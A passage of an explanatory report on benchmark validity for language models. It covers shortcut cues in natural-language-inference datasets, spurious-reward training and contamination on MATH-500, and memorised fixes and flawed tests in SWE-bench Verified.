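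Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not judge whether a hypothesis followed from its premise. It still correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items and 53.9% of the MNLI test items from genres in MNLI's training set. Always choosing the most common label would have given about 35% on either.

A hypothesis-only baseline like this shows that a benchmark contains shortcuts, but not that models given both sentences use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy items and 64.1% on its hard ones. The drop suggests that the model relied on the shortcuts, but 64.1% is still far above chance, so it must have used something else as well.

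McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for a different shortcut. When every word of a hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label in MNLI's training data is usually entailment (2,158 examples to 261). A model could learn to predict entailment from this overlap instead of learning to infer. It would then be right that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but wrong if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge".

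McCoy and colleagues built HANS, 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, half of which break the rule. Four models trained on MNLI were nearly always right on the pairs that follow the rule but mostly scored below 10% on the rest, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT, a transformer first trained on a large body of general text, was the strongest of the four. It scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%). BERT did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to its training data, so its design had not been the main obstacle.

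### Sentences without nouns

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, tested BERT on MNLI items with every noun deleted, and its score fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%. BERT still correctly labelled as entailment a pair with the premise "The, or Where the?" and the hypothesis "The of saving." Talman and colleagues concluded that the model was using cues that had survived the deletion. That must be right for this pair, but other pairs keep more of their sense. For example, a person might well guess that the premise "To be sure, not all are" contradicts the hypothesis "Every single is a". Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, extended the experiment to GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and found that performance stayed high on most of them.

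With large language models, contamination offers a second explanation, because a model might recognise an item even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight such models, along with smaller ones trained specifically for the task. They measured how much of its above-chance performance a model retains:

R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

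The clean score is the score on intact items, and the perturbed score is the score on altered ones. With three labels, chance is 33.3%. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% with the nouns removed. Subtracting chance from both scores gives an R of 100 × 39.5/54.5, or about 72. R would be 100 if the score didn't drop and 0 if it fell to chance.

Altered items also push some models towards a single answer, which lowers R for a different reason. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, and its R on raw accuracy was only 22. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had a model's numerical scores for the possible answers, they subtracted each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest, which raised DeepSeek's R to 49.

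They compared MNLI with ANLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues built to be harder (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019). Workers kept writing hypotheses until a strong model got one wrong or they ran out of tries, and other people checked the labels. This left fewer familiar cues. A hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 62% on MNLI but only 29% to 33% on ANLI's three rounds.

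With nouns removed, every system that answers directly, including RoBERTa, retained far more on MNLI (36–72%) than on ANLI (14–29%). Model size made little difference. The open model OLMo 3 retained 68% on MNLI with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion.

Cues explain only part of the contrast. ANLI also has longer premises, and by Nie and colleagues' count about a third of the items in its first two rounds involve numbers or quantities. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted only the numerals, the open models kept 96–98% of their performance on MNLI but only 65–71% on ANLI.

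Grok 4.7, the one model that reasons before it answers, departed from the pattern, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but in their table Mistral Large 3 kept only 36% on MNLI against 23% on ANLI. They had only raw answers for both models, and DeepSeek's results show how much raw scoring can lower the MNLI figure. They also ran Grok on just 400 items per task. It is too early to conclude that reasoning models don't show the contrast.

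### Searching for the items in the training data

Both explanations predict that a model will keep much of its score when the nouns are gone. They differ on which items should survive.

| Comparison | Prediction if models recall items | Prediction if models use cues in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Items found in the training data and other items | Found items lose less | No difference |
| Items solvable from the hypothesis alone and other items | No difference | Solvable items lose less, unless the cue words are gone |
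| New items in MNLI's style and new items without cues | Little survives in either | More survives in MNLI's style |

For the first comparison, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three indicators of contamination. For one, they hid a word and asked the model to fill it in, because a model that restores an arbitrary word exactly may have seen the item. Qwen3.8-27B restored 56.3% of the hidden words in MNLI. The hidden word often appeared in the other sentence of the pair, though, so the model could have copied it rather than remembered it. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 29.0%, about the same as on ANLI.

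Min-K%++, another indicator, is calculated from the words or word fragments to which the model gave the lowest probability, after adjusting for how predictable the text was at that point. A model that has trained on a passage should give even its unusual words a higher probability, so a higher value suggests exposure. The larger OLMo 3 had higher values on the first two rounds of ANLI (−1.07 and −1.03) than on MNLI (−1.88). Qwen3.8-27B showed no such difference.

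The most direct indicator is an n-gram count, a search of the training data for runs of n consecutive words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of OLMo's training data, which its developers publish, for 13-word runs from the benchmarks. They found the premises of about 72% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI, but only 21% in MNLI. Long hypotheses were rarely found (18 of 448 for MNLI). Those ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, so the model had probably seen the articles and not the benchmark.

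Exposure to the source text was therefore greater on the benchmark where models retained less, the opposite of what we would expect if they relied on recall. Exposure did not help within a benchmark either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared items whose premises they had found with the remaining items, for four open models, four test sets and five kinds of alteration. Of the 80 differences, 7 had a 95% interval that excluded zero, compared with about four expected by chance, and those 7 pointed in both directions.

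This null result is limited evidence against recall. The label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so training on a Wikipedia page that contains only the premise would not give a model the answer. A comparison using items whose hypotheses had also appeared would be more relevant, but each task had only 10 to 18 such items. An exact search also misses paraphrased and reformatted copies.

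In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) could check the training data of two models because they had trained them themselves. They found that overlap with that data had raised the models' scores on intact MNLI items by almost nothing. This result may not hold for models trained on other data.

Memorised facts can also help a model that has never seen the benchmark. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that three older models were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they judged the hypothesis to be true, regardless of the premise. The models seemed to use the names in the sentence to recall these facts. Deleting the nouns removes those names, so recalled facts probably explain little of the score that remains.

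Memorisation may explain more when a model is given the whole hypothesis but no premise. In that test, GPT-4o kept 37% of its performance on ANLI and 26% on MNLI, although ANLI was designed to have fewer cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with passages of evidence. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer. Yet five language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, most likely because they already knew the biomedicine.

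### Taking away the cue words

To test the shortcut explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained their own hypothesis-only classifier and divided the items into easy and hard, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. The larger OLMo 3 lost 7.5 points less on easy MNLI items than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. The smaller OLMo 3 and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern.

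Then they kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed function words such as "no" and "not". The advantage reversed, and easy items now lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones in all three models. There is no reason to expect this from recall, because a model that recognises an item with its nouns missing should also recognise one that still has its nouns and verbs.

The reversal is less useful for distinguishing shortcuts from understanding. Without "not", the hypothesis about the woman on the loading dock no longer contradicts the premise, so a model that understood both sentences would also change its answer. The result without a premise is better evidence of shortcuts, because a model given only the hypothesis can't infer how it relates to the premise.

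Only those three of the eight language models showed the pattern clearly on MNLI. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o's score fell 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a reliable advantage for easy items only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed none. All four are hosted models, which researchers can query only through a company's service. Their training data are unknown, so they may have memorised parts of MNLI.

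The method may also have missed an effect. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the hosted models on at most 2,000 MNLI items, and their classifier used only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It would count an item as hard if the item had a subtler cue, such as the word overlap that HANS tests for.

### New items in two styles

For the third comparison, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items. Most premises came from Wikipedia articles created after 1 September 2026 or from its daily news pages after that date. Two language models outside the eight wrote the hypotheses in two styles. In one, they followed MNLI's instructions and examples. In the other, they were instructed to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only pairs for which every label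 matched the intended one, which left 168 in MNLI's style and 148 in the other. The remaining 52 items paired sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article.

The percentages below are each model's retained performance, R.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
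| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | not run | not run |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their score on the MNLI-style items than on the other items, and about as much as they had on MNLI itself. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept less on the MNLI-style items than on the others. Within the MNLI-style items, removing nouns lowered scores by 11 to 28 points less on items the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the rest. This difference was reliable for seven of the eight models, including the hosted models that had shown no such effect on MNLI.

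By the likelihood-ratio rule, this result is strong evidence against recall as an explanation of the models' answers to the new items. The evidence about MNLI itself is indirect. Cues alone can produce this much robustness, but memory may still have added to it.

How much the cues contribute on MNLI is less certain. The classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the new MNLI-style items but 54.3% on MNLI, so the new items have stronger cues than MNLI itself. Language models also have their own writing habits. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on hypotheses from one language model did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on SNLI's human-written ones. Some of the difference between the two styles may come from such habits, or from length, since the cue-free hypotheses are longer.

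The samples are also small, so DeepSeek's four-point gap without nouns could easily be chance. The agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because all the models answered the same items. Most items were labelled by only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. On the 32 items with several labels, agreement was good, at 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

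### Why the original score cannot settle the matter

Models that rely on cues can still draw inferences, as the scores on intact items show. With every word in place, the eight models labelled 93–98% of the cue-free items correctly, only a little below their 98–100% on the MNLI-style ones. When the sentences had lost their nouns, the models did better if cues remained. What a model relies on when a sentence is damaged may therefore differ from what it uses when the sentence is intact.

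An MNLI score alone is weak evidence of how a model reaches its answers. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on the subject–object swaps in HANS, while GPT-4o scored 81.5% on MNLI and 94.6% on the new cue-free items. HANS and the cue-free items are different tests, and BERT had trained on MNLI while GPT-4o answered without examples. Even so, the two models would have looked similar on MNLI alone, with BERT slightly ahead.

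A strong model's errors don't establish a lack of ability either. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had missed and found some room for interpretation in every one. For one item, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same label as the model.

The 93–98% result supports the fairly narrow claim that these models can label simple sentence pairs without the best-known hypothesis cues. A high score on MNLI could not have shown this. The items were simple, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had discarded those on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label. The writing instructions removed well-known cues from the hypothesis, but a model could still have used overlap between the two sentences.

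## Mathematics problems: reasoning, recall and rewards that carry no information

Researchers found little sign that models were recalling the test items in sentence inference, but in mathematics at least one family of models has clearly seen some of the benchmark questions before.

Developers often improve a model's performance on mathematics problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those whose final answer matches the answer key, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. If the model then scores higher on a benchmark, the obvious explanation is that it has learned to reason better.

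Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether an answer was correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model that the Chinese company Alibaba built for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Which solutions earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
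|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those with the model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Those with the correct answer, using a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward was in effect a coin toss for each solution, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Training may have taught the model new mathematical skill, made it use a strategy it already had more often, or made it better at recalling test problems it had seen before. New skill is the least likely explanation for the gain from the random reward, because that reward carried no information about which solutions were right.

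The same spurious rewards did little for most models in the Llama and OLMo families, and made some worse. This also fits both remaining explanations, because those models had different training data and may have learned neither the strategy nor the test problems.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues favoured the strategy explanation. The model put Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions before they trained it, although it could not run code. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, wrote out what the program would print (10.816653826391969), and gave the correct answer, 3√13.

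The model's solutions were right 60.9% of the time when they used code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. During training with random or wrong rewards, the share of solutions that used code rose to about 90% or more. Averaged over the reward types, 58% of the model's gain came from problems on which it switched from prose to code.

The model may have used code on problems that were easier for it anyway, so these figures don't show that code caused the improvement. To test whether it did, Shao and colleagues changed how often the model used code. When they made every solution begin "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding the Qwen model for any solution that contained the word "python" also raised its score.

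Shao and colleagues also withheld rewards from solutions that contained Python. The reward for boxed answers then stopped helping, as the strategy explanation predicts. But the reward for wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, although it helped less on harder benchmarks. Code therefore can't be the whole explanation, and they suggest that training may also have helped in other ways, such as by making the model repeat itself less.

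### How random rewards can change a model

The training method, GRPO, compares solutions within a group. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the solutions with +1 more likely and those with −1 less likely. With random rewards, a correct solution is as likely to get −1 as +1, so the increases and decreases should cancel on average.

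Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move the probability of a word or word fragment. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with a limit of 20%. A fragment with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6 in one update, but a fragment with probability 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never stops it from rising. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some individual runs still improved by chance.

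Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They derive a bound on the bias from clipping and argue that this bias provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another model from the Qwen developers, and conclude that contamination of the Qwen-Math models can't be the whole explanation. But they also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes did harm. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task.

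Even if clipping is the cause, it does not help us choose between strategy and recall, because making likely words more likely will strengthen a remembered answer as readily as a useful strategy.

### Completing truncated questions

Wu and colleagues tested for recall by cutting benchmark questions short. In one example, they gave the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question exactly, asking for how many n the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

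The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The first row is hard to explain without contamination. The 2024 and 2025 questions from AIME, an American competition, are of the same kind, but Qwen completed six of the thirty from 2024 and none from 2025. The 2025 questions were written after its training data ended.

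A model that can complete a question doesn't necessarily remember the answer. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen answered 53.6% correctly, but it may have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it. Wu and colleagues found coherent working in many of these answers, including Python code that was never run. They suggest that the training data contained the problems with detailed solutions. If so, the rise in code that Shao and colleagues observed could partly reflect recall.

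Some of Shao and colleagues' evidence, however, suggests that Qwen was not just recalling stored answers. They report that it still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, where a stored answer would have been wrong. But when they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have learned a routine for a familiar type of problem without memorising each item. Nwadike and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Someone who has seen three problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, but someone who has seen 10,000 may only need to apply a familiar pattern to the next one.

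A low completion rate is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a benchmark. Wu and colleagues also tested the later Qwen3 series. Qwen3-14B-Base, which has had only general training on text, completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each, whereas Qwen3-14B, the version with further training, completed 7.4%. The further training more likely reduced the model's tendency to continue questions than erased its memory of them.

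### New arithmetic problems

If recall explains the gain from random rewards, the gain should disappear on problems that no model has seen. Wu and colleagues wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates expressions that take between 1 and 20 steps to work out. The expressions are built from whole numbers from 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from those numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step expressions.

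The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward only for exact answers would almost never be paid. Wu and colleagues used a graded one, where a is the model's answer, b is the right answer and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1)

The correct answer to one five-step problem is 8586.00036544592. An answer of 8586 would earn almost the full reward, and an answer off by 10 would earn about half. The results therefore measure how close the model's answers were, not the share of problems it got right.

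With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most a small gain on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which favour bad answers over good ones, quickly ruined the model's performance.

The steady improvement under correct rewards is evidence that reinforcement learning can add something beyond recall. Wu and colleagues describe this improvement as a transfer of skill from single steps to longer calculations. Because random rewards failed here, they also conclude that Qwen's strength at mathematics does not explain its gains from such rewards on other tests. They attribute the gains on MATH-500 mainly to contamination.

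That conclusion is too strong. RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Its problems are bare expressions, with no story to interpret or method to choose, so a habit like setting a problem out in code helps less. The strategy explanation could therefore also predict little gain from random rewards on these problems. New competition problems about as hard as those in MATH-500 would have been a better test.

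AIME 2025 comes closer, since its competition problems are new. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewards other than the correct one changed the model's score on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. The recall explanation predicts this difference. But each exam has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question, and Shao and colleagues describe the AIME results as noisy.

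### Gains from changing the prompt

Part of the puzzle comes from the low starting score. Shao and colleagues had used Qwen's official system prompt. Wu and colleagues got a similar score, 50.6%, with Qwen's official chat template, the standard text its developers put around a question. When they removed the template and gave the model only the question, it scored 72.2%, compared with the 70.8% that the model trained with random rewards had reached.

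Other prompts had similar effects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% by putting a single example in the prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text could help, and they report a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from one irrelevant prompt.

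Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that the same problem was widespread. Most reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardised evaluations. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Much of the reported improvement could therefore come from better elicitation, which a change of prompt or settings can achieve without training.

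Even the correct rewards look less impressive against these baselines. They brought the model to 78.5%, 3.1 points (about 15 problems out of 500) above the result with one example in the prompt. That lead is uncertain because the two figures come from different papers with somewhat different set-ups.

Prompt effects aren't evidence against recall, though. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen answered 20.2% of them with the template and 53.6% without it. A bare question probably resembles the web pages the model trained on, so removing the template may help the model recall answers as well as solve problems.

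### The search for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the network. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong rewards, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the questions and answers together rose. In Llama, both rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

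Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, one layer at a time. Accuracy recovered well for layers up to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could also raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in the circuit.

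The weak point of the experiments is how they identified recalled items. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would include questions the model got right by switching to code or following the required format. The experiments may therefore have located what training changed without showing that the change was recall.

Their choice of benchmarks raises the same doubt. They studied MATH-500 and Minerva Math because these showed the largest changes under spurious rewards. Yet Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen was given the first 60% of each of Minerva's 272 questions, it could complete the text of only one and answer only 2.9%. If the Minerva score still rose sharply, verbatim recall is unlikely to be the main reason.

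Yan and colleagues also saw a slight improvement on LiveMathBench, their uncontaminated control. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute the improvement to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, which is close to Shao and colleagues' explanation.

Shao and colleagues' account therefore still holds in part. Training with random rewards does seem to amplify a model's existing tendencies, such as using code. But on MATH-500 it may also amplify a tendency to recite what the model has seen, and none of these experiments shows how much each tendency contributes. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In a summary for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, they recommend using spurious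 rewards as a control. Measured against that control, the gain from correct rewards on MATH-500 falls from 29.1 points to 7.7.

### Estimating how much of a score is recall

A simple model shows what a comparison between public and fresh problems can establish. Suppose a model recalls a share m of the public items and always gets those right. On the rest, it has accuracy p:

public score = m + (1 − m)p

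If fresh items are equally hard, the score on them estimates p. Rearranging gives:

m = (public score − p)/(1 − p)

With a public score of 90% and a fresh score of 70%, m is 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds. Recall added only 20 points, not 67, because the model would have solved 70% of the recalled items anyway.

Now suppose the fresh items were harder, and the model would get 80% of the public items right without recall. Then m is 0.1/0.2, or one-half, and recall added only 10 points. If it would get 90% right without recall, then there was no recall, and the difference in difficulty explains the whole gap.

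Small samples add further uncertainty. If the 70% came from 100 fresh problems, its margin of error is about 9 points, so m could be anywhere from 52% to 74% even with perfectly matched difficulty. The formula also assumes that the recalled items are as difficult as the others, which may be false if people copy the easiest problems most often.

The formula can mislead badly when difficulty isn't matched, as Wu and colleagues' results show. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 43.6% on MATH-500 and 3.0% on LiveMathBench. Treating LiveMathBench as the fresh set gives an m of 42%, but the base version of the same model could complete only 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each. Most of the gap between the two scores must come from LiveMathBench being much harder.

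### Matched and altered problems

Hugh Zhang and colleagues published GSM1k in 2024 to test models on new problems as difficult as those in GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark. People wrote more than 1,000 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. The researchers checked that the two sets were similar in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The strongest models showed little or no drop, and all the models could solve many problems they had never seen. If a model fell from 80% to 72%, m would be 29% under the formula, which is a serious level of contamination but leaves most of the score intact.

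In GSM-Symbolic, published the same year, Mirzadeh and colleagues instead turned 100 existing GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. A model that had memorised the original answers should do worse on these, and they reported that scores fell when only the numbers changed. In another test they added an irrelevant remark, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Scores then fell by as much as 65%, because models often used the remark in their calculations, for example by subtracting the five kiwis.

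Desi Ivanova and colleagues later criticised the statistics. Each set of altered problems had only 100 items. A model that gets 90% right in the long run will vary by about 3 points (one standard deviation) from one such set to the next, so scores of 85% and 95% are both unremarkable. Chance could account for much of the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated as a sign of fragile reasoning, and for many of the individual models' drops. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder even for a model that is reasoning properly. This criticism doesn't explain the largest drops caused by irrelevant remarks, but those are evidence that models use a shortcut to choose operations, not evidence of recall.

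In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) also alter problems, but they look for scores that rise rather than fall. One or more copies of a model delete parts of a question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and another copy answers from what they pass on. In the control condition, a single copy passes the question on as fully as it can. On 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark, several models often did better with the damaged versions. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that fragments of the question had reactivated memories of the benchmark.

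The method could be applied to mathematics, but a rise in the score could have causes other than memory of the benchmark. Several damaged copies may together preserve more of a question than the single control copy did, or one rewording may be clearer than the original. Song and colleagues assume that such effects are small. They also tried different numbers of copies, and with only 100 questions, some of those conditions could beat the control by chance. Repeating the procedure on newly written problems would help, because memory of the benchmark could not cause a similar rise there.

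## SWE-bench Verified: software skill, remembered fixes and faulty tests

A competition math problem has one right answer, so it is fairly easy to grade, but a software bug can have many correct fixes. A benchmark of software fixes therefore needs tests that accept every correct fix and reject everything else. Otherwise, the score can be wrong even for a model that has never seen the problems.

### From issue report to hidden tests

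SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its items from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. The projects keep their code on GitHub, where a user can report a fault by opening an issue. A developer then submits a change, known as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code.

In the item django-11099, the issue is that Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames that end in a line break. Django compared each username with a pattern ending in "$", which in Python also matches just before a final line break. A developer fixed this by replacing "$" with "\Z", which matches only at the very end.

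The model gets the text of the issue and the repository, which is all the project's code, as it stood before the fix. Its harness usually lets it search the files, edit them and run commands. Evaluators then take its changes, called a patch, and run two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. For the username item, such a test could submit a name ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. Tests in the second set passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything they cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

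SWE-bench Verified is a 500-item subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 items, with three engineers checking each one, and removed those with unclear issues or unfair tests. AI developers soon adopted the score as a standard measure of progress in software engineering. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A score of 80% might seem to show that a system can do most of a software engineer's work, or at least that it can fix four out of five real faults unaided.

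### Errors that raise the score and errors that lower it

| Source of error | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The model saw the fix during training | Raises it |
| The issue text contains the solution | Raises it |
| The model finds the original fix during the test | Raises it |
| The tests are too weak to catch a bad patch | Raises it |
| The tests demand something the issue doesn't mention | Lowers it |
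| The grading software or test environment fails | Lowers it |

These errors can cancel out. Let q be the share of items that a system can repair by its own skill, r the share of those repairs that the tests wrongly reject, and w the share of the remaining items that it passes anyway:

score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)w

Suppose a model correctly solves 60% of the tasks (q), and the tests reject 10% of its correct patches (r) and accept 15% of its wrong ones (w). Its score is 54% + 6%, or 60%. This matches the true share, even though one in ten of the passing patches is wrong. If the benchmark's makers repaired only the tests that reject correct patches, the score would rise to 66%, six points above the true share.

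In the original SWE-bench, 32.67% of successful patches were for items whose issue text or comments already contained the solution, according to a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues cited in Song's *Cross-Context Verification* (2026). Evaluators can more easily stop a model from looking up a fix during the test. The research organisation Epoch AI explains on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it blocks network access and deletes the part of the repository's history that comes after the issue, but neither precaution affects what a model remembers from training.

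### What models remember of the fixes

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each item for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the original fix (the reference patch), so a separate judge model noted how much of each answer went beyond what the questions had revealed. Gemini 3 Flash was given little more than the item's ID and produced details of the username issue and the new pattern from its fix.

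The other two published examples are weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It wrote a line that stops if either the username or the password is missing, as the real fix does, though the hint hadn't mentioned passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but the model put the line too early, before Django looks for a username supplied under another name. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the old code, which any model can read during the test. The examples show that the models had seen some of this material, but not how much that raised their scores.

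In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The repositories had 764 files on average. Models named a correct file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified items, but for at most 53% of 245 similar issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. Because some issues mention the file, Liang et al. also calculated accuracy separately for issues without a file path or import statement.

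In a second task, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to write them again without a specification. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the original on SWE-bench, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks.

General familiarity with a popular project may be enough for a model to reach the 53%. The extra 23 points may come from memory of the benchmark's issues, greater familiarity with its projects, or more predictable file names. For example, a model could guess that an issue about scikit-learn's RidgeClassifierCV involves a file on ridge regression. A model that names the correct path may not remember the fix, and during the real test an agent can search for the file.

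### The same item in separate sessions

Song tested for recall by checking how much a model's answers vary across sessions. The method assumes that a model's fixes will vary if it works them out each time, but not if it remembers them. In March 2026, Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine items, each in five sessions with no shared history.

For each of two items, the one about usernames and the one about missing usernames, the model wrote the same patch in all five sessions, in about five seconds and without written analysis. In separate runs with the tests, these two items passed in all 10 attempts. The other seven items passed in none of 35 attempts. The patches varied on six of those seven, and on the last they were almost identical but unlike the reference patch.

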